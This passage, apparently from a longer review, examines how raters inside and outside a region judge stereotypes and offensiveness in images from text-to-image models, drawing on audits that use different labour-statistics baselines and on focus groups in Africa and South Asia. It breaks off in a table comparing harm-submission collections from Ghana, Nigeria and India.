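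The category "Africa" is so broad that an Egyptian counted as in-region for a picture of a Nigerian shop, though an Egyptian who has never visited Nigeria may know it only from the media. This probably makes the measured difference between insiders and outsiders smaller than it would be for individual countries. Only one person per region judged each item, so a disagreement about a particular picture could reflect two individuals' tastes. The averages are more reliable, although they depend on about 20 people per region, some of whom completed hundreds of items and others fewer than ten.

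The account of what outsiders accept has weaker support than the comparison for real photographs. Hall and colleagues based it on inspecting pictures that raters disagreed about, and they do not report how many of those pictures were stereotyped. They also did not ask raters whether a picture was stereotypical, so an outsider who ticked "Africa" for a mud hut was saying only that such huts do exist there.

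### Residents' scores in 27 countries

In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate how well generated images reflected their own surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). The images came from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and showed ten common things, including a house, a road, a wedding and a kitchen. Each person rated 80 images, half from prompts that named the person's country and asked for a "typical" example, and half from prompts that named no country.

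| Country of raters | No country in prompt | Country in prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 | 1.24 |
| Chile | 2.15 | 3.12 | 0.97 |
| Finland | 2.03 | 3.62 | 1.59 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

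Adding "United States" to the prompt barely changed the American scores, which suggests that the models generated something close to American surroundings by default. The difference between raters in different regions was especially large for houses. When the prompt named no country, DALL·E 2's houses averaged 3.95 among raters in the United States and Canada and 2.09 among everyone else.

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) found a similar default without using raters. They used CLIP to compare Stable Diffusion's images of household objects with images made by adding "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa" to the prompt. When the prompt named no region, 96% of the kitchens and 99% of the front doors were closest to the North American version.

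India's high score does not fit this pattern neatly. Basu and colleagues found that scores rose with a country's population (a correlation of 0.64) but had no relation to its income per person, and they suggest that the training data may contain many images from populous countries. People in some countries may also rate more generously. The study can't separate these explanations, because residents rated only images meant to show their own country. The gains in the last column are more reliable, because the same people rated both sets of images.

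The study also tested whether CLIP could replace the raters. Where people scored DALL·E 2's images higher when the prompt named the country, CLIP did too in 98.7% of cases. But when CLIP was used to predict which of two images residents would find more representative, it matched their choice only 52.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. CLIP apparently detected which country an image was meant to show, but not whether the image looked like that country to people who live there.

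A score of 3.5 means that residents found the images moderately familiar, not that they were free of stereotypes. Nobody outside each country rated its images, so the study cannot show what outsiders would have accepted. It also missed many of the places where the problem may be worst. The team tried to recruit in 88 countries but received only three responses from Kenya, two from Nigeria and none from Egypt, Thailand or the Philippines. South Africa was the only African country with enough responses, and no country in Southeast Asia had enough. Recruitment has improved somewhat since then, and *CulturalFrames* (2025) had raters in ten countries, including Iran and China.

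### Is a male doctor a stereotype?

Prompts for professions raise the same problem, even though the images need not show a place. A doctor in a generated image usually looks like a man or a woman. Researchers typically judge whether a model's images are skewed by comparing the share of women in them with the share of women in the profession, which varies by country.

Women made up 24.4% of Japan's doctors at the end of 2024 (84,971 of 347,772), according to the country's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. In Latvia, the share was more than 70% in 2023, according to Eurostat's *Healthcare personnel statistics* (2025). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reported an average of just over half across its members that year.

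Suppose a model draws 100 doctors and 75 of them are men. This nearly matches the real share in Japan, where 75.6% of doctors are men, but in Latvia fewer than 30% are. The OASIS stereotype score measures the excess over the real share, so the same images would score 0 with the Japanese baseline and more than 0.45 with the Latvian one.

An even gender split would still be inaccurate for some countries. A model that draws 50 male and 50 female doctors is close to the OECD average, but it shows about 26 fewer men than Japan's statistics imply and at least 20 more than Latvia's. If the prompt names either country, a developer could use that country's statistics. If the prompt is only "a doctor", someone has to choose a target, such as the user's country, a world average or an equal split, and labour statistics can't determine which is right.

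Labour statistics also can't show whether an image is stereotypical in the sense of matching a widely held belief. People in Latvia might picture a doctor as a man, for example because of foreign films, even though most of the doctors they meet are women. A picture of a male doctor in Japan can fit both the statistics and the stereotype. The statistics can, however, show whether a set of images exaggerates the proportion of men.

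### American baselines in profession audits

The best-known audits of professions used the United States as their baseline. Bianchi and colleagues had Stable Diffusion generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations and compared them with 2021 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. An automatic method based on CLIP classified every generated flight attendant as a woman, although women are only a slight majority of US flight attendants. It classified 99% of the generated software developers as White, while 56% of US software developers are White.

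Bianchi and colleagues say they used a US baseline because the training data were assembled in the United States and earlier research had found American norms in models of this kind. They therefore tested whether the model exaggerated American patterns. A US baseline makes sense for showing that a model distorts the society it learned from, but a user in Riga or Osaka may care more about whether it distorts theirs.

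In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) took both their list of 146 occupations and their baseline shares from the same US bureau. To avoid assigning a gender to invented people, they generated 2,040 images from prompts that named a gender and an ethnic group, had software sort these into 24 clusters of similar images, and checked which cluster each picture of a worker fell into. Women hold about 47% of US jobs in the middle fifth of occupations, but for those occupations 32% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images and 6% of DALL·E 2's fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

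Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that their work leans towards forms of discrimination that matter in the West. This limitation is more serious for ethnicity than for gender, because their ethnic groups began with a list from the US census, and many countries' statistics have no equivalent categories. A researcher could replace the American share of female doctors with the Japanese share, but might find no equivalent for the American share of Hispanic doctors.

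Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, used Finland's workforce as their baseline, sorting occupations into five groups by the share of workers who are women. They then generated four images of each occupation with DALL·E 3 and Ideogram in spring 2024. The share of Ideogram's images showing women fell within the Finnish range for all five groups. In the balanced group, where women hold 40 to 60% of the jobs, 48% of Ideogram's images showed women, compared with 3% of DALL·E 3's.

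Leppälampi and colleagues point out that some occupations would belong to a different group in another country. By their cut-offs, medicine is dominated by women in Latvia and by men in Japan. Ideogram's good result therefore applies to Finland and might not hold in other countries. DALL·E 3's result depends less on the baseline, because if women appear in 3% of the images for a whole group of occupations, the images are likely to under-represent them almost anywhere.

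Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters by comparing the same images with two baselines. The 13 models were on sale in the summer of 2025. For 25 occupations usually associated with men, 93.0% of the images showed men, 11.9 percentage points above men's share of those jobs in the United States and 8.5 points above their estimated global share. The models exaggerated the male majority by either measure, but the exaggeration was about 40% larger with the US baseline.

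For occupations associated with women, the images showed men 22.5% of the time, compared with 17.0% in the US data and 19.7% in the global data. On average, then, the models drew too many men for these occupations, although Contreras describes the result as a shortage of men. They also drew too many men for occupations associated with men.

For a model near the borderline, the baseline can decide the verdict. Contreras scores each model by how far its images are from an equal split, relative to how far the real workforce is:

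amplification = (share of men in images − 0.5) / (share of men in the workforce − 0.5) − 1

Google's Imagen 4 Fast drew men in 88% of the images for male-typed jobs and 24% of those for female-typed jobs. With US data, the formula gives about +22% for male-typed jobs and −21% for female-typed jobs. The average is +0.6%, a slight exaggeration of real differences. With global data, the figures are +10% and −14%, and the average is −2.0%, a slight reduction. The averages are close to zero mainly because an excess of men raises the score for male-typed jobs and lowers it for female-typed jobs.

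These baselines are approximate. Contreras, who works for a company that sells automated tests of this kind, used four language models to look up the labour figures. A global average also hides differences between countries and may match very few of them. Still, the exercise suggests that for models this skewed, changing the baseline affects the size of the bias more often than its direction.

Researchers still often use American statistics for comparison. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) again used figures from the US bureau. In that study, Midjourney drew a man for 73.9% of 134 prompts about occupations that did not specify gender. The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described the work, so changing the wording of a prompt can shift the result by about as much as changing the country would in some cases.

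### What raters have been asked about professions

No published study appears to have asked raters in several countries to judge the same images of professions. Human raters in profession audits usually have a simpler task. For *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), three crowd workers per image labelled the gender, race and age of the people shown, but did not say whether the image was a stereotype.

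Dai and colleagues asked twelve raters to decide whether each claim was a real stereotype in society before scoring the images. The raters agreed most on the scores for gender, with a coefficient of 0.65. Twelve people are too few to compare countries, and raters who agree that "doctors are men" is a stereotype may still disagree about whether it describes their own society.

A crossed design like that of Hall and colleagues could test whether people in different regions disagree more about how typical an image is than about whether it is stereotypical. Raters in Latvia and Japan could judge the same images of male and female doctors. Labour statistics suggest that the two groups would differ about how typical a male doctor is. They give much less reason to expect disagreement about whether the image is stereotypical, since people in both countries may know the belief that doctors are men.

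## Stereotypical and offensive as separate judgements

Researchers have to ask whether an image is stereotypical and whether that same image is offensive to find out how often people make one judgement without the other. Kiden and colleagues asked both questions in a follow-up to their workshops, whereas ViSAGe's offensiveness scores came from ratings of words rather than images.

### Eight groups judge their own countries

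The team wrote 13 prompts, such as "a birthday party in [country]", and used each one for eight countries: Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. Google's Gemini generated three images per prompt, or 39 for each country and 312 in total. Researchers from the eight countries judged the images of their own country, as did 16 outside evaluators, whom the team recruited because they were easy to reach. Each country had two outside evaluators, so a typical group had three people.

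Each evaluator first wrote down what the images should and should not contain. For each image, they then answered three questions about how well it matched the prompt and real life, followed by "Are there any stereotypes?" and "Are there any demeaning connotations?" They also rated their satisfaction and chose one of five faces, from happy to unhappy, to show their emotional reaction. Afterwards each group discussed the images.

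The evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and demeaning connotations in about half of those, or roughly 37% of all the images. The rates varied widely by country. The Swiss group called every image stereotypical and none demeaning. The Ugandan group called 60% of its images demeaning, and the Nigerian group 3%, or about one image out of 39. The other five groups must have called nearly half of their images demeaning on average for the overall figure to reach 37%, so the low Swiss and Nigerian rates were exceptions.

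The Ugandan evaluators objected that Gemini drew only rural places and poor people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One said that a house in 2025 did not have to be a grass-thatched hut. Another worried that such images would discourage foreigners from visiting, which could damage tourism and the economy.

The Swiss group also thought about tourism but came to the opposite conclusion. Both groups were looking at clichés, but the other group's suggested poverty, whereas the Swiss group said theirs showed an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes, partly to attract visitors. They also felt that Switzerland had more control over how other people see it.

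Despite its low figure, the Nigerian group criticized the images. Its members said that none of the breakfasts met their expectations, and they and four other groups complained that the clothes were too heavily patterned or out of date. The Nigerian group apparently saw most of these faults as mistakes, not insults. The South Korean group, by contrast, found it demeaning or insensitive when Gemini mixed in Chinese and Japanese elements, because people often misunderstand East Asian cultures.

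Ratings also varied with the subject of the image. Birthday parties had the highest levels of both stereotypes and demeaning connotations, while the evaluators called only 15% of the breakfasts demeaning. Gemini's Irish parties had leprechaun hats, shamrocks and flags, as on St Patrick's Day. The Mexican group saw decorations from the Day of the Dead, an autumn holiday, and blamed the 2017 Pixar film *Coco* for making these decorations seem part of everyday life.

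The 75% figure probably overstates how often ordinary prompts produce stereotypes. Four of the 13 prompts asked for something "typical" or "traditional", and others asked for a landmark or a mythical figure. Writing down expectations beforehand may also have made the evaluators more alert to clichés. Gemini often produced nearly identical images when similar prompts came close together, so the 39 images for a country may amount to fewer independent examples. Each group saw only its own country's images, so the differences between groups could come from the images as well as the evaluators.

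### Disagreement within a country

In three of the groups, people from the same country disagreed about what was demeaning or how much it bothered them. For the prompt "a person in Nigeria", the only woman in the Nigerian group called the result demeaning and was dissatisfied with it. The two men did not find it demeaning and rated their satisfaction 4 and 5 out of 5. She was also the only member of the group who still lived in Nigeria, so the disagreement could reflect either gender or residence. Because the two men lived abroad, the 3% figure mostly reflects the views of Nigerians outside the country.

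In the South Korean group, only the youngest member called several images demeaning. One was a face with "double eyelids", a crease in the upper lid that Korean beauty standards favour. She felt such images reinforced lookism, or discrimination based on appearance. The other two members, a woman and a man both aged 57, saw nothing demeaning in that face. Kiden and colleagues suggest that younger Koreans may be more sensitive to the issue. However, the youngest member was also one of the researchers, who had spent months thinking about harmful images.

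Irish participants who lived abroad reacted more negatively to repeated images of people drinking Guinness than those who lived in Ireland. The images reminded them of microaggressions, or small everyday slights, that they had experienced abroad. In the Nigerian group, by contrast, the participant living in Nigeria was the more offended. Where a person lives may well affect how offensive they find an image, but these two cases give no reason to expect the effect to always be in the same direction.

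The Swiss participants disagreed about how well Gemini had depicted "a person in Switzerland". The image showed Bavarian lederhosen, which are German. The group's only Swiss German gave it 1 out of 5 for coherence, while the two French-speaking Swiss gave it 4 and 5. A panel of only French-speaking Swiss would have missed the mistake.

### Agreement in very small groups

Kiden and colleagues calculated agreement coefficients for each group and question. These are the results for six of the groups:

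| Group | Stereotypical | Demeaning | Average of all seven questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Mexico | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Ireland | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Kazakhstan | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| South Korea | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Nigeria | −0.35 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

The agreement coefficient is undefined when everybody gives the same answer to every image. If all the answers are "yes", the agreement expected by chance is 100%, so the calculation is 0/0. The two Swiss scores of 1.00, which would normally mean perfect agreement, must therefore come from a convention for filling in undefined results. Without them, the Swiss average falls from 0.29 to 0.01.

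The score is also extremely sensitive to a single answer. If three people each judge 39 images and give 116 "no" answers and one "yes", they agree completely on 38 images. But with so few "yes" answers, chance would produce the same amount of agreement, so the score is exactly 0. If one Swiss evaluator had called one image demeaning, the Swiss score would have dropped from 1.00 to 0. A single "yes" may also explain the Nigerian score of 0.00 for "demeaning".

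A strongly negative coefficient can mean that one evaluator has a different standard from the others. For example, if one evaluator says "yes" to 31 of the 39 images and the other two never do, the coefficient is −0.35, the same as the Nigerian score for "stereotypical". Other patterns of answers could also produce that score. With three evaluators, the coefficient is not enough to tell whether Nigerians in general disagree or whether one evaluator in this group uses the word more freely.

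Kiden and colleagues conclude that groups of similar people agree more. They point to the Irish and Pakistani groups, which both consisted of women of about the same age and had the highest average agreement. But the Irish group agreed mostly on how well the images matched the prompt (0.61) and real life (0.73). Its agreement on whether they were stereotypical was barely above chance. The Ugandan group also had low agreement about which images were demeaning (0.09), although it judged many of them to be so.

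The percentages and coefficients are therefore weak evidence about whole countries. The reasons people gave are more informative. One Swiss group recognised clichés everywhere and objected to none of them, which shows that people can find images stereotypical without finding any of them offensive, but not how common this is among Swiss people.

### Ratings from 64 countries and territories

Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *CuRe*, asked about offence and stereotypes on a much larger scale. They chose 300 cultural items, including foods, clothes, buildings, celebrations and famous people, from 64 countries and territories (25 in Europe, 16 in Asia, nine in Africa, seven in South America, five in North America and two in Oceania). Three image models generated each item from a prompt that only named it, such as "An image of jiaozi". Three people whose nationality matched the item then rated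 each model's version, producing 2,700 completed surveys.

The raters scored offence from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("a lot"). The team gave them no definition or examples of offence, to avoid influencing them. For stereotypes, however, the team showed raters in the main study examples first, because it had found in a pilot a "vast gulf" in what people took "stereotypical" to mean for AI-generated images. The examples included criminals drawn as Black men, African cities drawn as slums, Palestinians drawn as militants and chief executives drawn as white men.

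Most of these examples are insulting, so raters may have learned to look for insulting stereotypes and overlook pleasant ones. The examples also all concern people or cities, while most of the items in the study were things such as noodles, hats and bridges.

The average scores were low for all three models. The Global North here means the countries that the United Nations trade agency classes as developed, and the Global South means those it classes as developing:

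| Model | Offensive, North | Offensive, South | Stereotypical, North | Stereotypical, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 2.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.29 | 1.36 | 1.75 | 1.91 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.86 | 1.82 |

For items from the Global South, the newer models scored lower on both stereotypes and offence. For items from the Global North, they scored higher on stereotypes but slightly lower on offence. Each average for the North comes from 369 ratings. From the oldest model to FLUX.1, the stereotype score for these items rose by 0.21 points, which is probably more than chance would produce, while the offence score fell by 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. This suggests that the images of Northern items became more stereotyped without becoming more offensive.

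Items from Asia scored highest for both offence (1.55) and stereotypes (2.04), and items from Oceania scored lowest (1.24 and 1.52). North American items scored higher than South American ones on stereotypes (1.79 against 1.67) but lower on offence (1.29 against 1.34). These differences are small. Rege and colleagues did not publish the two scores by country, so their results can't show whether Swiss and Ugandan raters differ as sharply as they did in the Gemini study.

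The raters also did not necessarily live in the country they were judging. The team matched them by nationality, and many said they identified more with that country's culture than with the culture of the country they lived in, which suggests that some were immigrants. Individual scores could also be inconsistent. When the prompt named a Norwegian folk costume, one model drew a landscape of fjords. Two raters wrote that the image did not show the costume, but one gave it 1 out of 5 for how likely the item was to be found in Norway and the other gave it 5.

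### How the wording changes the answer

The stereotype scores in CuRe average below 2.1 out of 5, while the groups in the Gemini study saw stereotypes in three quarters of the images. The two studies used different images and asked different questions. The groups in the Gemini study were asked whether there were any stereotypes, so a single shamrock in the background would count. CuRe's raters scored how much an image reflects stereotypes, and could notice the shamrock but still give a low score.

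Dai and colleagues told their raters which stereotype to look for, which makes the scores less ambiguous. However, the raters could not report stereotypes that the researchers had not thought of, and they did not rate whether the images were offensive.

Some questions combine the two judgements. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) uses a checklist that asks whether images "reinforce a negative stereotype" about gender, clothing, food and other attributes. The Swiss evaluators could have answered "no" to every such question, which would have suggested that Gemini did not stereotype Switzerland.

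It also matters whose reaction a question asks about. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters scored potentially unsafe generated images from 0 to 4, first for how harmful or offensive they found each one themselves, and then for how harmful or offensive other people would find it:

| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
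| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

Every group gave higher scores for other people than for itself. The groups also differed less when judging for others, with the gap between women and men falling from 0.23 to 0.09 and the gap between Black and white raters from 0.43 to 0.20. Raters who report little offence may still know that an image would upset somebody else. The wording of the question may have encouraged them to think of such a person. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reproduces the instructions for a similar task, in which the second question asks how "any other people" would find the image. That could mean people in general or the most sensitive person the rater can imagine.

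Kiden and colleagues asked about demeaning connotations without specifying whose reaction mattered. The Ugandan evaluator who worried about tourists was thinking about what foreigners would conclude, while the Irish participants abroad were thinking about their own experiences. Part of the difference between countries could come from people interpreting the question slightly differently.

### Which stereotypes people object to

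Few people may consider a stereotype harmful even when almost everybody recognises it. In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found this in a study of image search errors in which software labels an object that is not in the photograph. They asked 80 people in the United States which of 80 everyday objects were stereotypically associated with men or women. When somebody identified a stereotype, the researchers asked whether it was harmful.

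More than half of the respondents recognised a stereotype for just 13 of the objects, and nobody did for 18. The link between women and hair dryers was one of the best known, recognised by 17 of 20 people, but respondents rated it the least harmful stereotype about women. Only 12 of 23 recognised a link between women and ovens, yet they rated it the most harmful.

People's explanations suggest why. The most common reason for calling an object stereotypical was descriptive, for example that women often carry handbags. When people called a stereotype harmful, they mostly said that it prescribed how men or women should behave. An oven can imply that a woman belongs in the kitchen, but a hair dryer implies little about what she should do.

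In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues showed people search results containing different kinds of error. Participants, especially women, generally found errors that reinforced a stereotype more harmful. But men tended to find it worse when the software wrongly identified cosmetics or necklaces on men than on women. These errors caused offence even though they went against the stereotype. A system that removed only stereotypes would miss them, but removing everything people disliked would mean treating a man in a necklace as a fault.

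People can also recognise a flattering stereotype without being offended by it, and psychologists have found cultural differences in how people react to such stereotypes. In five studies reported in *When Compliments Fail to Flatter* (Siy and Cheryan, 2013), US-born Asian Americans and women who heard a compliment such as "Asians are good at math" or "women are nurturing" felt worse, and thought less of the person who said it, than those who heard no stereotype. Siy and Cheryan (2016) explain that such compliments make people feel like members of a group instead of individuals, which conflicts with the value American culture places on individuality.

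By this account, the same compliment should cause less offence in cultures that value individuality less. Devon Proudfoot makes a similar point about women praised for being cooperative at work. In *Women resent compliments about communality at work* (2022), a Cornell University news release, Proudfoot says that the effect of such expectations depends on the culture the women grew up in.

This explanation doesn't fit the Gemini study well. Switzerland usually counts as an individualistic country, but the Swiss participants did not object to flattering images, and the person who did object to an idealised image was South Korean. The study can't refute a psychological theory with three people per country, and complimenting someone in person is different from showing them a picture of an imaginary stranger. Reactions may depend more on what the picture implies. Nobody in Switzerland has to live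 up to a picture of a pretty Alpine village, but a young Korean woman can take an idealised face as a standard for how she ought to look.

### Accurate images and emotional reactions

An image can also be accurate and still seem degrading. In one of the earlier workshops, participants asked Gemini for images of children engaging with technology, then African children, then children in a Congolese village. For the first prompt, Gemini showed children in what looked like a museum. A South African participant said that the village picture reflected everyday economic realities in rural Africa. A British participant objected that the African children looked "regimented" while the others were relaxed, and compared the style to images from aid organisations.

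One woman was talking about the pictures' accuracy and the other about their message, so they were not contradicting each other. The message came partly from the contrast between the pictures, and someone who saw only the village picture might have missed it. Neither woman was from the Congo, and a Congolese viewer might have judged both points differently. The complaint about Kampala was different because the Ugandan evaluators thought the pictures were both demeaning and inaccurate.

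In the Gemini study, neither emotion nor satisfaction correlated strongly with the answers about stereotypes or demeaning connotations. Groups that reported more demeaning images tended to report less positive emotions, but there were only eight groups and some did not fit the pattern. The Swiss and Kazakh groups were both emotionally neutral about their images, although the Swiss group found none of them demeaning and the Kazakh group found a relatively high share demeaning.

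The Irish group's discussion shows that a positive rating can hide an objection. Its members gave fairly positive emotional ratings to pictures of Irish families, many of which included alcoholic drinks. The happy faces they marked on the form reflected their laughter at people gazing adoringly at pints of Guinness, but not one woman's complaint that everybody must think the Irish do nothing but drink.

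## Harms that local raters find and outsiders miss

Someone from outside a region may not recognize an image as harmful because they don't know what it means there, or because they know and still consider it harmless. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani et al., 2026) describes a picture of a cat's eye that some participants in Nigeria flagged as harmful because they associated cats with witchcraft. A rater in Norway would probably not flag it, whether or not they knew of the association.

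If raters miss a harm because they don't know the local context, a developer can explain the image to them or hire people who already understand it. More information won't make raters agree if their values differ, so the developer then has to decide whose values the ratings should reflect.

### Explaining the reference and asking again

Researchers can have outsiders rate an image before and after reading an explanation of its local reference, which helps separate missing knowledge from different values. Suppose 80% of in-region raters call an image harmful but only 20% of outsiders do. If 65% of the outsiders call it harmful after reading the explanation, the gap has shrunk from 60 points to 15. Missing knowledge then accounts for up to 45 points of the original gap, and the remaining 15 more likely reflect different values.

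Knowledge could account for less than the full 45 points, since people may change their answer just because a researcher has drawn attention to the image. To check for this, the researchers could give a second group of outsiders a fact that has no bearing on harm, such as the breed of the cat. If that alone raises the share from 20% to 30%, knowledge accounts for only 35 points. The wording also matters. Raters can be told that "some people here associate cats with witchcraft", but telling them that "people here find this picture offensive" would give away the answer.

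No published study appears to have run this test on generated images. The nearest experiment, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), used text. In it, 828 people in the United States rated how toxic social media posts were to one of eight groups, including Muslims, women and Asian people. Half the ratings of each post came from members of the group and half from other people. The raters saw posts first without context, then with an earlier comment and a reply, both written by a language model. Adding this context reduced disagreement between members and non-members for posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups.

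Unlike explaining a reference, adding a conversation to a post can change what the post means. For example, a friendly reply can make a hostile remark look like a joke between friends. A rater who changes their mind after seeing the reply may not have learned anything about the original post.

In the experiment, members and non-members disagreed about 27.5% of the posts, and the non-members were more often the ones who saw harm. Posts about Asian people were the main exception. These results come from one country, but they are a reason not to assume that outsiders always underestimate harm.

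Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judge 1,580 posts. The majority verdict differed between countries on 692 of them. Two of the researchers read 400 of these and assigned likely reasons for the disagreement. They attributed 44.3% to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as personal bias on a divisive topic. Missing information could therefore explain at most about 18%.

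However, the researchers inferred these reasons from the posts without asking the raters. A rater who misses sarcasm about Singaporean politics may also lack local knowledge, so the share due to missing knowledge could exceed 18%.

Raters can also report that they don't understand something, but this is an unreliable measure of what they miss. In *D3CODE* (2024), a study of offensive language, people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania were more likely to choose "I don't understand" than people in India, the Arab world, Latin America, East Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. They may have understood less or been more willing to admit it. Raters who don't know that a reference exists also won't choose this option.

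### What participants from South Asia noticed

For generated images, most of the evidence about local knowledge comes from asking local people what they see. In *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) recruited 36 people who knew Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8) well. Seventeen were academic researchers and nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields. The study accepted people who lived abroad but excluded those who had visited only as tourists.

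Each participant attended two 90-minute focus groups with others from the same country. In the first, they discussed good and bad portrayals of their culture. They then suggested subjects for images. The researchers turned these into 120 prompts and ran them on four image models, including DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. In the second session, each person reviewed images from four or five prompts, and the group discussed what the models got right and wrong.

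Participants found that the models often failed to recognise South Asian subjects. *Heer Ranjha* is a famous love story about a couple from rural Punjab, but the models drew a lone man, who one participant thought looked like a monarch from northern India. The models also failed to imitate well-known painters from all three countries, though they could easily imitate Monet and Picasso.

The models also used one culture as the default for many others. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants thought the "South Asian family" looked Indian. Pictures of Bangladesh's Language Day, which commemorates the struggle for recognition of Bengali, contained Hindi text. A rater who can't read either script would probably miss this mistake, but could understand it after a one-sentence explanation.

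Participants also complained about familiar clichés. Peshawar appeared as a dusty street with a few rickshaws, without the markets, frescoes and old woodwork that one Pakistani participant had hoped to see. An outsider may assume that the whole city looks like this. Information about Peshawar could correct that assumption, but people might still disagree about whether the picture demeans the city.

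Qadri and colleagues say that such images reproduce an "outsider's gaze", a way of portraying a culture that reflects the assumptions of more powerful people outside it. They connect this gaze with Orientalism, a Western tradition of depicting Asia as backward and exotic. One Indian participant compared the images to tourists' photos.

An outsider can come from the same country as the people depicted. A Dalit academic, from the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, objected that images of Dalit life showed dirt and hardship but none of its songs, dances or celebrations. Only participants from oppressed castes described these clichés in depth, so a developer who recruited raters by nationality alone could easily miss them.

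No outsiders rated the images in this study. Participants said that people from elsewhere would not know enough to recognise the mistakes. This is plausible for the Hindi text, but Qadri and colleagues did not test it. They also acknowledge that their participants, who all spoke English, may mostly represent wealthier city dwellers. Each prompt produced only four images for review, too few to show how common any of these failures were.

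### Replacing scores with discussion

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores are a poor way to record such judgements. It borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between a "thin" description of a wink, which records that one eye closed, and a "thick" description, which explains what the wink meant to the people involved. A thin evaluation might check whether a picture contains the right building, while in a thick evaluation people from the community discuss what the picture means to them.

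To develop the method, they worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Participants wrote prompts about their own surroundings, commented on the resulting images alone, and then joined a four-hour workshop. The researchers grouped the comments into five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a real thing look right? | The models could not draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower correctly |
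| Missingness | Is something expected absent? | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches |
| Specificity | Does it belong to this culture in particular? | Clothes in a picture of Pakistan looked Arab |
| Coherence | Do the parts fit together? | People were boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
| Connotation | What does the picture imply? | Every man in the pictures of Pakistan had a beard |

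A researcher could show raters anywhere a photograph of the Lotus Tower, but other local knowledge is harder to pass on. Participants who tried to explain why a picture was wrong could sometimes say only that it had "a vibe". This is a problem for the test of explaining the objection to outsiders and asking them again, because outsiders who still disagree might have been persuaded by a better explanation.

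The workshops also revealed gaps in knowledge within countries. Pakistani participants discovered that they celebrated the festival of Nauroz differently. One described egg-breaking contests in the northern town of Skardu, while another had never heard of the festival in Lahore or Karachi. Participants can learn about such differences from each other in a few minutes of discussion.

Participants found it harder to settle what a picture should show. Some Pakistani participants worried that images of women in traditional clothes made the country look old-fashioned, while one argued that a picture should represent the culture and not a small minority of women. They also debated whether images should leave out electricity poles and stray cats to make cities look better. This disagreement was about values, since everyone knew that Pakistan has electricity poles. Qadri and colleagues call such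 disagreements "ontological" and say that discussion helped to resolve some of them.

This study comes close to the test, because people judged the images alone before talking about them. But the evidence that they changed their minds comes from what they said in the workshops, since the paper reports no scores from before and after the discussion. All the participants judged their own region, so the study does not show what outsiders would have learned.

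The main objection to thick evaluation is that it doesn't scale. Four hours with 37 people takes 148 hours of participants' time, not counting transcription and translation. Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on about 5 million votes. Workshops also produce arguments rather than the score for each image that a reward model needs. *Judgment Sieve* (2023), which tested deliberation as a way to reduce disagreement in group judgements, also cautions that the success of deliberation depends on the participants and the task.

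Qadri and colleagues accept that their method is hard to scale, but argue that this shows the limits of scale, because there is no single correct way to depict a society. They would keep thin methods for things like landmarks and use discussion for social norms and connotations. This division seems sensible, because workshops can reveal, for example, that a rating form should ask about coherence or connotation, and a larger group can then answer the new questions. However, the paper leaves open how developers should use the results to change a model.

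### A larger search in Ghana, Nigeria and India

PLACES, the project in which participants flagged the cat's eye, combined local workshops with large-scale data collection. Rastogi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, partnered with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and the Indian cities of Mangalore in Karnataka and Phagwara in Punjab. They chose places outside the capitals and largest cities because people there rarely take part in safety testing.

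Students first learned about image generators and discussed harms that mattered locally. They then wrote prompts and looked at up to 12 images for each. They submitted any harmful image they found, along with the prompt, the type of harm and the group it targeted. Lecturers at the same university checked the submissions.

The team compared the results with *Adversarial Nibbler*, an open online challenge with the same submission form:

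| Collection | Prompt-image pairs | People who submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 6,565 | 81 |
| Nigeria | 5,152 | 183 |
| Karnataka | 7,536 | 140 |
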